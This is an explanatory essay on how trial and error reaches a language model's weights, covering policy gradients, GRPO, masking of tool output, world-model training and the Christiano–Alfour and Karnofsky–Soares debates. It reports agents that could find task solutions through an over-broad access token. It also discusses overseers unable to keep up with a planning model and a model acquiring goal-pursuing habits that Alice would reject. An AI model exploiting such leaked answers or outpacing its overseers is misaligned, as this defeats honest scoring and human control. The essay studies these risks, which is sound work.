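# Whether trial and error on real tasks provides training signal for AI models

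## The question, and what a reader needs to know about training

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and coding assistants, get most of their knowledge from training on existing text. Developers then train them further on tasks such as searching the web, writing code or operating software, and use a score for each result to adjust the model. In everyday use, too, a model may try several approaches until one works. People who build these systems and people who worry about controlling them disagree about whether, and how, a model learns from such trial and error. The answer affects what future models will be able to do and whether their supervisors could understand how they do it.

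Paul Christiano and Gabriel Alfour took opposite sides in a written conversation in December 2022, and a few lines of it contain most of the disagreement. Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue.) Alfour was at Conjecture, an AI safety company that hosted the conversation as one of a series, each about two hours of typing in a private Slack channel, and later published the transcript.

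Christiano had sketched a supervision scheme in which one AI proposes plans and another helps people judge them, but Alfour doubted that the judge could keep up. Alfour argued in the transcript from Conjecture that if developers train the planning model on harder and harder real-life tasks, it will at some point have learned enough heuristics (reusable ways of tackling a kind of problem) to develop new ones faster, and "without having to store them in its weights". Contact with the world would shape those new heuristics far more than the training objective would, and people are bad at modelling that contact.

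Christiano asked how interacting with the world gives a model heuristics. In his view, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, builds up heuristics that help the model do well on tasks. He thought interaction matters only as part of evaluating whether the heuristics help, and as part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Alfour replied with the example of a model that does many internet searches, finds teaching techniques and tries them, with the first nine failing and the tenth working.

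Christiano did not deny that this could happen, but answered that the story applied just as well to a supervising model as to a planning one. The two then argued about how the supervisor learns. They left open what the nine failures and the one success do to the model.

### What training changes

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The calculation depends on numbers called **weights**. Training sets the weights, and they don't change when the model later reads new text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a family of models in unusual detail. The largest has about 379 billion weights, which take up 758 gigabytes.

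Improving the weights requires a measure of how badly the model is doing, called the **loss**. When the task is to predict text, the loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and rises to 4.61 when *p* is 0.01.

**Gradient descent** lowers the loss by small steps. For every weight *w* it works out the slope of the loss *L*, meaning how much *L* would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, and then it moves the weight a little way downhill:

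*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The number *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For the largest K2 model it peaked at 0.00014. (The optimizers that developers use in practice rescale the steps, but the principle is the same.)

Christiano's argument relies on this formula, in which events in the world can change the weights only through the loss. The formula's other changes to the weights are routine, such as shrinking them all slightly at each step. If a model discovers a very effective technique while in use, but nobody computes a loss from what happened, its weights stay the same.

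**Pretraining** applies this procedure to a huge body of text, traditionally most of it human writing. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, in about 450,000 steps of around 33.5 million tokens each. The team's pipelines had produced around 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the K2 family's pretraining, so "human writing" describes this data only loosely. The team then continued the same kind of training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set that included records of AI agents working through tasks. A model can therefore be trained on a good deal of other people's and other models' trial and error before it tries any task itself.

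Pretraining produces a **base model**, which has a great deal of knowledge but little tendency to use it helpfully. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete. Given a request to explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old, a base model may well continue with four more homework questions.

Most of the time spent building a model goes into the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on another fully documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, says that its 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days, including about 47 for the base model. All the later stages took about nine days, and only part of that time went to having the model act on tasks for a score.

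### Acting for a score

In **reinforcement learning** (RL), a model acts, something scores its actions, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes RL as positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. That is accurate if "feedback" means a change to the model's weights rather than a comment the model reads.

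The unit of this training is the **episode**, one complete attempt at a task from the prompt to the final score. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), for example, trained a model with 4 billion weights to control a robot by writing Python code. Each episode begins with an instruction, the robot's starting state and the first camera images. The model reasons, runs code and gets back text or new images, and repeats this until the attempt ends. In each round of training, the model attempted 16 tasks 8 times each, for a total of 128 episodes. The score at the end is the **reward**, and the researchers compared each episode's reward with those of the other seven attempts at the same task. They used no human demonstrations.

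The K2 team's training for web search comes closer to Alfour's example. The team made a specialist copy of its largest model and gave it questions that take several steps of research to answer. The copy could query a search engine, open pages and submit an answer. Another language model then set the reward by checking the answer against the known correct one. Each batch held 64 questions with 32 attempts at each, or 2,048 episodes.

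The checking model in this arrangement is the **overseer**, which is the person, model or combination of the two that judges a model's actions and so sets its reward. The information overseers can use varies a good deal. The overseer for web search had an answer key. For office work, where the K2 model had to produce finished documents, a judge model checked the files against a list of criteria. Christiano had in mind a person who questions an AI assistant about a plan's likely effects and then decides on a score.

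A model's **context** is the text available to it while it works: the prompt, its own reasoning and notes, and whatever its tools have returned. In K2's search training, the context could hold about 96,000 tokens, and by the end of the run an average episode filled about 62,000 of them. The model had written only about 10,000 of those. The other 84 per cent or so was tool output, mostly search results and web pages.

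The K2 team excluded that 84 per cent from the weight updates. Training adjusted how likely the model was to produce the text it had written itself (the queries, the reasoning and the final answer) and did not teach it to reproduce the pages it had read. A web page that describes a good teaching technique can therefore appear in thousands of training episodes, but it can influence the weights only through what the model does after reading it.

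### Two senses of learning from a trial

We can add detail to Alfour's example by imagining a model that is tutoring a child in fractions. Its first nine explanations fail, but the tenth, which has the child fold a strip of paper, works.

Suppose first that this happens in ordinary use, after training has ended. The nine failed attempts and the success are all in the context, so for the rest of the session the model can keep using paper folding, and it may even extend the idea to decimals. In an everyday sense, it has learned something. But the context is lost when the session ends. The next child gets a model with the same weights and the same opening prompt, so it is just as likely as before to start with the first failed explanation.

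A developer can make a lesson last beyond one session by having the model write a note saying that paper folding works for fractions, saving it, and loading it into the context of later sessions. In Christiano's description of the storage available to models, gradient descent puts information into the weights, models read and write text in a context, and tools can fetch more text for the task at hand. A saved note may outlast many sessions, but it is still text rather than a change to the weights, and the lesson is lost if someone deletes the file.

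If the same session takes place during training, it is called an episode, and an overseer scores it, perhaps by how the child does on a test afterwards. The score enters the loss through a formula called the policy gradient, and the weights shift so that what the model did becomes slightly more likely, or slightly less likely if the score was poor. The effect is small because, in a run like K2's, this would be one of two thousand episodes in the batch. But the next session starts from an altered model, even though its context contains nothing about strips of paper.

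"The model learned from the trial" can mean that its weights changed or that the result is in its context. A simple way to tell which is to clear the context, remove any saved notes, bring in a new child, and see whether the model uses paper folding sooner than it used to.

Alfour's example does not settle whether he meant learning in the weights or in the context. He had introduced the planning model as one that learns by RL while it works on real tasks, which suggests that its weights change. But he had also described heuristics that the model need not store in its weights. His worry makes most sense if the learning happens in the context, because no training loss has been applied to what a model works out there during use. Christiano's reply is about the weights, where it is nearly true by construction. It applies much less to the context, and he did not claim otherwise. Later in the same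 conversation, he agreed that a model with a workspace as simple as pencil and paper can, in principle, do kinds of thinking qualitatively different from those inside the model itself.

The two kinds of learning can also mix. Training can reward the general habit of trying several techniques, keeping track of them and dropping the ones that fail. That habit is then stored in the model's weights, while the fact that paper folding suits this particular child is in its context. Someone who saw the model learn quickly from experience might attribute the speed to training or to context, depending on which they already believed in.

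### What the two sides disagree about

Christiano's claim that interaction matters "only" as evaluation combines several separate questions, and a person could agree with him on some and with Alfour on others.

One question is how a result changes the model's weights. The tutoring episode contains ten trials and perhaps a single score. In the K2 team's method, every token the model wrote in an episode gets the same score, so the nine bad explanations would get as much credit as the good one. Unless something separates the good explanations from the bad over many episodes, training will reinforce many bad ones.

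Another question is whether the trial adds anything that existing data lacks. The model found its technique on a web page, and pretraining had very probably covered similar pages. If so, the trial showed that the technique worked when this model used it with this child, but it supplied no new idea. People's intuitions differ most sharply on whether that information is a small addition or the whole point of the trial.

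Even if trials add something, how much they add can be hard to determine. In K2's search training, the specialist's average score rose from 55.4 to 61.8 per cent, with no further gain after the first 20 steps. That average leaves out episodes that ran past the length limit. If those episodes are counted as failures, the score barely changes, from 47.6 to 47.9 per cent.

Who judges the result also matters, because in training a technique "works" if the overseer gives its result a high score. While building K2, the team gave the agents' test environments an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub. The token mistakenly also gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks. If the score measured only whether a solution was correct, an agent that looked up the answer would score as well as one that worked it out.

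The last question is whether an overseer can learn the same thing as the model it oversees. This was the real disagreement between Christiano and Alfour. Christiano held that a supervising model would have all the same data, including the results of the same experiments. Alfour could not see how it would learn techniques that the planning model had learned by acting in the world. Part of the answer depends on where the lesson is stored. Anyone with access to the context can read a note about paper folding, but a slight shift spread across 379 billion weights is much harder to read.

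## How the result of a trial reaches the weights

An overseer's score is one number, but a large model has hundreds of billions of weights to adjust. The **policy gradient** is the rule that turns the number into a change to each weight. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the rule in a general form. For a single weight *w*, the change is

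Δ*w* = *η* × (*r* − *b*) × ∂ log *p*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the learning rate, as in ordinary gradient descent, and *r* is the reward. The baseline *b* can be the average of recent rewards, for example, so *r* − *b* is positive when the result was better than usual and negative when it was worse. In the last factor, *p* is the probability the model gave to the action it took, and the slope of log *p* gives the direction to move *w* to make that action more likely. The update moves *w* in that direction if *r* is above *b*, moves it in the opposite direction if *r* is below *b*, and leaves it unchanged if they are equal.

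Pretraining's loss on a token is −log *p*, so one gradient descent step changes *w* by *η* × ∂ log *p*/∂*w*, the formula above with 1 in place of *r* − *b*. Reinforcement learning therefore trains on the model's own output much as pretraining trains on a web page, except that the trial's result scales each step and can reverse it.

The formula contains no description of the world, so it can be used without calculating how a child's understanding of fractions, or a search engine's ranking of pages, would respond to a tiny change in one weight. No one can calculate that. Williams proved that the average update still points towards higher expected reward, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the action just taken. The child affects *w* only through *r*, which expresses Christiano's claim about interaction in algebra.

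Williams also covered episodes with many steps and a single reward at the end. For these, the rule adds up the slopes from all the steps and multiplies the total by the same *r* − *b*.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a family of mathematical models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called **group relative policy optimization** (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the other answers serve as the standard of comparison. Answer *i* gets the advantage

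*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage replaces *r* − *b* and is the same for every token in the answer. To keep the model from changing too fast, GRPO also caps how much a shift in any token's probability can add to the update, and penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions. Their 7-billion-weight model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers often sample far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

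### Ten techniques in ten episodes

Suppose that, in Alfour's example of nine failures and a success, a developer runs the tutoring task ten times from the same prompt and the model tries a different technique each time. Paper folding gets a reward of 1 and the other nine techniques get 0. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = +3 and each failure gets (0 − 0.1)/0.3 = −1/3.

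The update makes paper folding more likely and the other nine techniques slightly less likely. In a simplified model that learns only how to choose among the ten techniques, each technique starts with a probability of 10 per cent. One large step (a learning rate of 1, applied to the score behind each choice) raises paper folding to 13.4 per cent and lowers each of the others to 9.6 per cent. A real training step changes the probabilities much less, but the changes add up over many steps. The model will then try paper folding sooner, even in a new session, because what it learned is stored in its weights.

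Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count more. If half of a group succeeds, each success gets +1. If only one attempt in a group of 64 succeeds, it gets about +7.9, while each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. One lucky success can therefore affect the model far more than any other attempt at that question, which is useful unless the attempt was scored as a success by mistake.

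But separate episodes don't share a context, so the model in the tenth run has no record of the nine techniques that have already failed and may well try one of them again. If it picks at random among ten techniques each time, ten runs have only about a 65 per cent chance of including paper folding.

### Ten techniques in one episode

In Alfour's own version, all ten attempts are in one context, and the overseer scores the episode as a whole.

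Suppose the developer runs ten such episodes. In five, the model keeps going until it reaches paper folding, and in the other five it gives up after three failures. The successful episodes get an advantage of +1 and the unsuccessful ones get −1. Each successful episode also contains nine bad explanations, and every token in them gets +1 too. But the early bad explanations also appear in the abandoned episodes, where they get −1, so the two effects roughly cancel. The clear difference between the two sets is that the model continued after the third failure in the successful episodes.

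Paper folding also appears only in the successful episodes, so training reinforces it, but what becomes more likely is trying paper folding after nine other explanations have failed. Some of that may carry over to the start of a fresh session, but the reward doesn't require it, since an episode that reaches paper folding on the tenth try gets the same reward as one that starts with it. Training also covers many other tasks, such as teaching spelling, where paper folding may be useless but persistence still helps. Over a long run, training can build the habit of trying new explanations into the weights without storing the fact that paper folding works.

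Some details of the method can have the opposite effect. If an episode allows only five attempts, a model that leaves paper folding until tenth will score zero, so training will favour trying it early. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each episode's contribution by its length, so each token in a first-try success counts about ten times as much as a token in a success that took ten tries of the same length.

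*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a habit of this kind forming. The researchers trained models to answer factual questions with the help of a search engine, and rewarded only final answers that exactly matched the known ones. In the first 100 training steps, a 7-billion-weight model mostly learned to cut filler words. After that it searched more and more often, and its reward rose substantially. No one had told the model that a second search was worth making, but episodes with more searching tended to end in correct answers.

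### When every trial fails

If all ten techniques fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Each advantage then has a numerator of zero, so the model learns nothing from the attempts. It also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds. In both cases the standard deviation is zero too, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual remedy, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty for drifting may still change the weights, but it carries no information about tutoring.

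This happens often. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give the chance that a group of *N* attempts, each with probability *s* of success, produces exactly zero update:

*s*ᴺ + (1 − *s*)ᴺ

At a success rate of 10 per cent, the chance that all ten attempts in a group fail is 35 per cent. At a success rate of 1 per cent it is 90 per cent, and even in groups of 64 every attempt fails about half the time. Some developers save effort by skipping any group whose rewards are all the same. *ReTool-Video* (2026), which describes training a model to answer questions about videos, did this with groups of only four attempts.

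With a different baseline, failures would change the weights. If *b* is a running average of past rewards and equals 0.1, each failure has *r* − *b* = −0.1, which makes the technique it used less likely. However, the lost probability spreads over everything else the model might do, most of which is no better, so the updates don't favor paper folding specifically until the model tries it.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded several models for producing one particular line from a film and gave no reward for near misses. One model produced the line 3.5 per cent of the time before training and 99.9 per cent afterwards. Another went from 0.5 to 10 per cent. A third model, larger than either, never produced the line in 10,000 samples before training and never produced it afterwards.

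When the researchers gave partial credit, scoring answers by how closely they resembled the line, the model that had stalled at 10 per cent reached nearly 50 per cent. They saw the same pattern on a single competition mathematics problem, where a model's success rate rose from 3.9 to 10.2 per cent with a pass-or-fail reward, and to 92.2 per cent with credit for each of five intermediate results. But the judge that awarded this credit worked from a known solution. A tutor's overseer could give partial credit only if it already knew what a half-successful way of teaching fractions looks like, and in Alfour's example nobody knows that in advance.

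### What the model did and what it saw

Most developers, including the K2 team, leave tool output out of the weight updates. This follows from the policy gradient formula, whose last factor is the slope of the probability of what the *model* did. The probability that a search engine returns a certain page doesn't depend on the model's weights, so its slope is zero and it adds nothing to the update.

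Training code can easily treat text the model only read as if the model had written it, because a language model calculates a probability for every token in its context. If the code computes the loss over a whole transcript that includes a web page, a successful episode trains the model to reproduce the page, and a failed one makes the page's text less likely, even if every word of it is true. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the result as "nonsense gradients dressed up as learning". The usual remedy is to multiply each token's loss by a mask, a list of ones and zeros with a zero for every token the model didn't write.

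*ReToolSQL* (2026), on training a model to write database queries, gives another reason for the mask. Query results contain rows from the database, and a model trained on them might memorize the rows instead of learning how to inspect a database. The mask affects only the loss, so the rows remain in the context and the model can still use them to decide on its next query.

Jin and colleagues measured the mask's effect by training a 7-billion-weight model with and without it on questions from two datasets, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the search engine's library, and then testing it on seven datasets. The model's average share of exactly correct answers was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and the masked version did better on all seven. (These runs used PPO. With GRPO the model learned faster at first, but the reward later collapsed.) The unmasked model still beat the same type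 of model given retrieved passages without any such training, which averaged 0.304, so training on the wrong tokens had reduced the benefit of the training but not eliminated it.

So the model trains on its own output, not directly on what it reads. A fact from a web page can still reach the weights if the model repeats it and the episode scores well. *R-Search* (2025) describes a system that masks the documents a search returns, but asks the model to restate the useful evidence in its own words and trains on the restatement. Similarly, if the tutoring model writes "folding paper helps with fractions" in its reasoning and the episode succeeds, that sentence becomes more likely.

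### Training on successful attempts

A simpler method is to let the model attempt each task several times, keep the attempts that worked, and train on them with the ordinary pretraining loss. With the ten separate tutoring episodes, the developer would keep the paper-folding transcript and delete the other nine. In policy gradient terms, the multiplier is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

*DeepSeekMath* compares versions of this method on a model with 1.3 billion weights. One version used only attempts collected from the starting model, while another kept drawing new attempts from the model as it improved. The two did about equally well early on, but fresh attempts did clearly better later, because by then the model was producing answers that the starting model seldom produced. GRPO outperformed both. It makes failed attempts less likely as well as making successful ones more likely,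 and it scales each change by the size of the reward.

The gap between reinforcement learning and training on successful attempts can be much larger on tasks with many steps. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), by researchers at Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College, reports tests of both methods on two sets of tasks. In ALFWorld, a model does household chores in a house described in text, using commands such as "go to sidetable 1". In τ² Bench, it acts as a customer service agent, using software tools while it talks to a simulated customer. On ALFWorld, training on successful attempts raised the success rate from 13.0 to 34.4 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81.0 per cent. On τ² Bench, the untrained model scored 31.9 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent after training on successful attempts and 38.0 per cent after reinforcement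 learning.

Keeping only successes also does nothing about the case in which every trial fails, because there is nothing left to train on.

### Learning to predict what happens next

A failed attempt still produces an observation. When a model explains fractions to a child and the explanation fails, the child may frown, or say that a quarter must be bigger than a half because four is bigger than two. A developer can train the model to predict that response from the explanation. The model then learns from each failed explanation, whether or not a later one succeeds, and nobody has to score the attempts.

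Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested two ways of training a model on the results of its own actions, in eight environments that included web shopping, travel planning and household tasks. They started from expert demonstrations. At each step the model proposed alternatives to the expert's action, and the researchers carried them out and recorded the results. If the task was to book a flight, for instance, the model might enter an invalid date and get an error message. In the first method, the researchers trained the model to predict these results and then to imitate the expert. In the second, the model compared the results of its own action with those of the expert's and explained in writing why the expert's was better, and the researchers trained it on the explanation together with the expert's action.

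Both methods beat plain imitation in every environment and with all three models tested, but the margins varied widely. On web shopping, prediction raised one model's success rate from 41.8 to 60.2 per cent. On travel planning, written explanations raised another model's from 17.2 to 32.2 per cent. On answering questions by search, the gains were 0.6 to 3.3 points. In three of the environments, the researchers then added reinforcement learning, and the advantage remained.

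Zhang and colleagues' comparisons also help to show whether the gains came from seeing the real results of actions. On web shopping, an 8-billion-weight model that only imitated the expert scored 47.3 per cent. Training it on its own explanations of why an action was wrong lowered the score to 25.0 per cent when it wrote them without seeing what the alternative actions led to, but raised it to 58.2 per cent when they were based on real results. A version trained to prefer the expert's action to its own alternatives, without ever seeing the consequences, reached 53.1 per cent before its training collapsed.

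The gains from prediction may be smaller than reported. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reproduced the method and found that it scored 83.1 per cent on ALFWorld, against 82.5 for plain imitation, and 43.3 on τ² Bench, against 43.7. Both differences are within the margin of error. The reproduction's imitation baseline on ALFWorld was also stronger than the original's, which left less room for improvement.

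They proposed a different way to use the same kind of data, without expert demonstrations. The model reasons about what an action will lead to and writes a prediction, and the reward is 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to what happened. A separate model measures the closeness by turning the texts into lists of numbers. GRPO then adjusts the weights. This is reinforcement learning, but it rewards the model's predictions and gives the model no signal about whether it completed the task. The success rates below are averages over three runs, with a 7-billion-weight model on ALFWorld and an 8-billion-weight model on τ² Bench.

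| Training | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Imitating its own successful attempts | 34.4 | 33.3 |
| Predicting the next observation word for word | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Reward for predicting its meaning | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for completing the task | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for predicting its meaning, then for completing the task | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Rewarding good predictions raised success by 19.6 points on ALFWorld and 6.9 on τ² Bench. This worked as well as rewarding success itself on τ² Bench but fell far short of it on ALFWorld, perhaps because a model can predict that a knife is probably on the countertop and still manage a long chore badly. Even so, the share of invalid or inefficient actions on ALFWorld fell from 59 to 39 per cent. A control run that rewarded the model only for using the right format gained about two points on ALFWorld and almost nothing on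 τ² Bench, so the gains are hard to attribute to better formatting.

Word-for-word prediction made both models worse when no other training followed it. Zhang and colleagues had used it before imitation training, which would have repaired some of the damage. One difficulty is that observations contain many details nobody could predict. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) gives product names, ID numbers and random strings as examples, and proposes replacing the usual loss of −log *p* with 1 − *p*. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the gradient of the new loss is a hundredth as large, so an unpredictable order number no longer dominates the update.

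Some developers mask tool output while others train on it because they are using different formulas. Multiplying the gradient for a web page's text by the episode's advantage is a mistake, but adding a separate loss for predicting that text is legitimate, because that loss doesn't change sign when the episode fails. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning on successful transcripts. It keeps the data and procedure the same but extends the loss to cover what the terminal printed.

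*ECHO* (2026) adds such a loss to reinforcement learning for models that work by typing commands into a terminal. When the prediction loss had a weight of 0.1, performance on the tasks levelled off or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict and no longer useful. A tutor trained this way could likewise settle on explanations that predictably confuse students.

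All of this is consistent with Christiano's account, since the observation affects the weights by entering a loss. But the child's confused remark then provides much more information than whether an explanation worked. The model learns to produce the content of the remark, so it can learn something different from each of nine failures.

### Training on written feedback

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, while a written comment can point out where an explanation went wrong. Song and colleagues studied how to use such comments to train a model that won't receive them after training. In their setup, a model with 8 billion weights attempted a problem, a model with 235 billion weights wrote a critique, and the smaller model tried again with the critique in its context.

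The obvious method is to reward the learner for both attempts. On a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, this did nothing for first attempts: the model solved 35.2 per cent of puzzles on the first try, against 37.3 per cent after ordinary GRPO with no critiques. It had learned to make use of comments, which is no help when there are none. (The method wasn't always so poor. On a puzzle involving grids of ones and zeros, it raised first-try success from 12.5 to 95.0 per cent.)

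Song and colleagues tried two ways of getting the content of the critique into the weights. In one, self-distillation, the model writes an improved answer after seeing the critique, and training then makes that answer more likely when the model sees only the original problem. In the tutor example, a supervisor's comment would prompt the switch to paper folding, and the update would teach the model to start with paper folding next time, without the comment.

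The choice of baseline mattered. Suppose that every first attempt fails and every revised attempt succeeds. GRPO would compare the revised attempts with one another, giving each an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from them. Song and colleagues instead compared them with the average of the first attempts, which gives each an advantage of +1.

Their other method trains the learner to predict the critique, alongside the usual reinforcement learning. This can provide training signal even on a problem the learner never solves, because there is still a critique to predict when the revision fails.

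On the logic puzzles, self-distillation raised first-try success to 80.2 per cent, and learning to predict the critiques raised it to 88.0. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On a standard set of 500 problems, the model scored 52.6 per cent after ordinary GRPO, 54.8 after self-distillation and 56.7 after learning to predict critiques. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critiques came from a model with about 29 times as many weights as the learner, so some of the improvement probably came from what the critic already knew rather than from the trials.

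## The view that gradient descent builds the skills and interaction only tests them

Christiano's remark that interaction matters only as evaluation can be read as a modest claim or a strong one. He defended the modest claim, that a trial contributes to a model's skills only to the extent that its result enters the loss. The strong claim is that a model can acquire the skills from existing records, such as books, code and transcripts, with no trials of its own. Accepting the modest claim doesn't require accepting the strong one, and developers who pay for thousands of episodes of reinforcement learning presumably accept only the modest one.

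### What the modest version leaves open

The argument for the modest version of this view is that events in the world can affect a model's weights only through the loss. This describes how trials affect the weights, but the word "only" makes trials sound less important than they may be.

If a model never tries the right thing, gradient descent has nothing to reinforce, as happened with Clay and colleagues' film line. The world also helps determine what the model does. For example, when a child makes a confused remark, it goes into the context, and the model's next explanation depends on it. People can accept the modest version whether they think trials are indispensable or add almost nothing.

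At least one method can update a model's weights from new material without running gradient descent on that material. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, from the company Sakana AI. A second network, trained beforehand, takes in the material and directly produces a small set of changes to the model's weights, in effect approximating the changes that thousands of steps of gradient descent would have made.

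### Records of other people's trials

The strong version of this view starts from the fact that human writing is full of trials. Teachers describe lessons that failed, and programmers list the fixes they tried before one worked. Much of what people write down is therefore the result of somebody's intervention. This matters because the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that a system which only fits observed data cannot reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the data in a scientific paper are still interventional for a reader who didn't write it, and that the same is true for a language model trained on the paper.

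A further argument is that predicting such text well can require reasoning like the writer's. Suppose a researcher's notebook records a failed experiment and then the next one. A model that has learned only the style of notebooks might assign equal probability to ten plausible experiments. If we treat the choice as a single token, its loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. A model that can work out what the failure implied, and gives the right experiment a probability of 0.9, has a loss of 0.11. Gradient descent therefore favours any computation in the model that serves the same function as the researcher's reasoning, provided that small parameter updates can produce it.

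Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) presents an extreme version of this idea in a thought experiment. A network about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, becomes capable of standing in for today's best alignment researchers through pretraining alone. Its developers then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to get it to act exactly as one researcher, Alice, would. Nearly all of the network's skill in this story comes from predicting text, and the episodes do little more than select whose behaviour it produces.

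Karnofsky chose the set-up because it seemed relatively safe. He and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be relatively safe, but Soares doubted that training would produce one. Early on, the model can lower its loss by learning that Alice's favourite colour is blue, or that when she finishes examining one neuron she moves on to another. Eventually these easy patterns run out. The model must then predict what Alice will try after she has decoded every neuron, and nothing in the record matches that situation.

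Soares thought one of two things must then happen. The model may have picked up general habits of pursuing goals, such as asking what the work is for, gaining knowledge and resources, and removing obstacles. Those habits let it make progress as Alice would, but they are also useful for almost any other goal, including ones Alice would reject. Or the model lacks those habits and works aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again or writing a lot without making progress.

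Karnofsky wasn't persuaded. He thought a system could do very good alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not especially reflective, and he put Soares's confidence in the opposite view at about 85 per cent. He proposed that Soares should change his mind if AI systems trained much like those of 2023 produced alignment work as good as a decent published paper while showing few signs of reflecting on their goals. Karnofsky would change his own mind if AI was often the lead author of research as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but still produced no comparable alignment research.

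The exchange assumes the strong version and offers little evidence for it. Karnofsky himself wrote that learning to do such research from next-token prediction felt unrealistic. Still, Soares points out that surface imitation stops working where the research becomes new, so the strong version requires prediction to have built methods that keep working beyond that point. Whether those methods would be dangerous is a separate dispute. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a harmful subroutine forming inside the imitator.

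### Learning to experiment from recorded experiments

Lampinen and colleagues tested a small part of the strong version. Their main task had five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. For five steps, the agent could set one variable at a time and see what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and had to choose which variable to change.

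The agent learned only by imitating a scripted expert, which set each variable in turn, worked out how they influenced one another, and took the best action. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training data, even through other variables, but it was the main influence on E in the tests, so an agent that had memorized which variables mattered would fail.

The trained agent earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the best ones more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or relying on correlations. Although it had never taken an action during training, it could run the experiments and use a kind of result it had never seen.

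Two further tests show that this result depended on letting the agent intervene and on training it with varied records. Agents that could only watch the variables, not set them, did much worse, so a model that has learned from records how to experiment still has to carry out the experiment. The original training data covered 1,277 network structures. An agent trained on 428 coped less well with new structures, and one trained on 195 coped poorly.

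Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. It played a game with objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. One of these features secretly mattered, and the model earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in that feature. It could change an object, pick it and see whether it earned a reward, and after three such experiments it made a final choice. Its prompt contained four example games in which only two of the features mattered, and the test used the third. The model could generalize to the third feature only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

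One variation bears on Alfour's nine failures. The expert in the example games normally ran all three experiments in a fixed order, with texture last. The researchers also tried an expert that stopped once it found the right feature, as a sensible person would. When texture was never the right feature in the examples, no example contained more than one failed experiment, and the model did far worse on the test. Records that leave out most of the failures may be a poor source for learning to persist through them.

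These results support a narrow form of the strong version. The agents chose from a short list of actions and applied a familiar kind of experiment to an unfamiliar system, whereas Alice would have to devise a new kind of experiment. Lampinen and colleagues expected models with some active training to develop more robust strategies, and they didn't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. Later evidence fits the expectation about active training, including the gains over plain imitation that Zhang and colleagues reported.

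### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Lampinen's expert began each episode without the information it needed, so its records showed how it found that information. But many experts act on knowledge that their records leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed what can go wrong when a model learns from such experts and then acts for itself.

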